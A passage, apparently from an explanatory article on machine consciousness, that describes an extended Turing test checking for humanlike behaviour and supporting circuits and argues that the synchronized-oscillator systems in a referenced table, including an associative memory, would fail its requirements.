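3. It has a sense of self linked to the conductor and influenced by feelings such as pain.

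Their extended Turing test checks both for humanlike behaviour and for circuits that do these jobs. They acknowledge that a system could pass without being conscious, and that one with a very different kind of consciousness could fail.

None of these requirements calls for a shared rhythm, so synchronized oscillators would have no automatic advantage. All five systems in the table would fail. The associative memory comes closest to having a representation, because its phases can stand for a picture, but it cannot distinguish a picture that came from outside from one that came from its own stored patterns.
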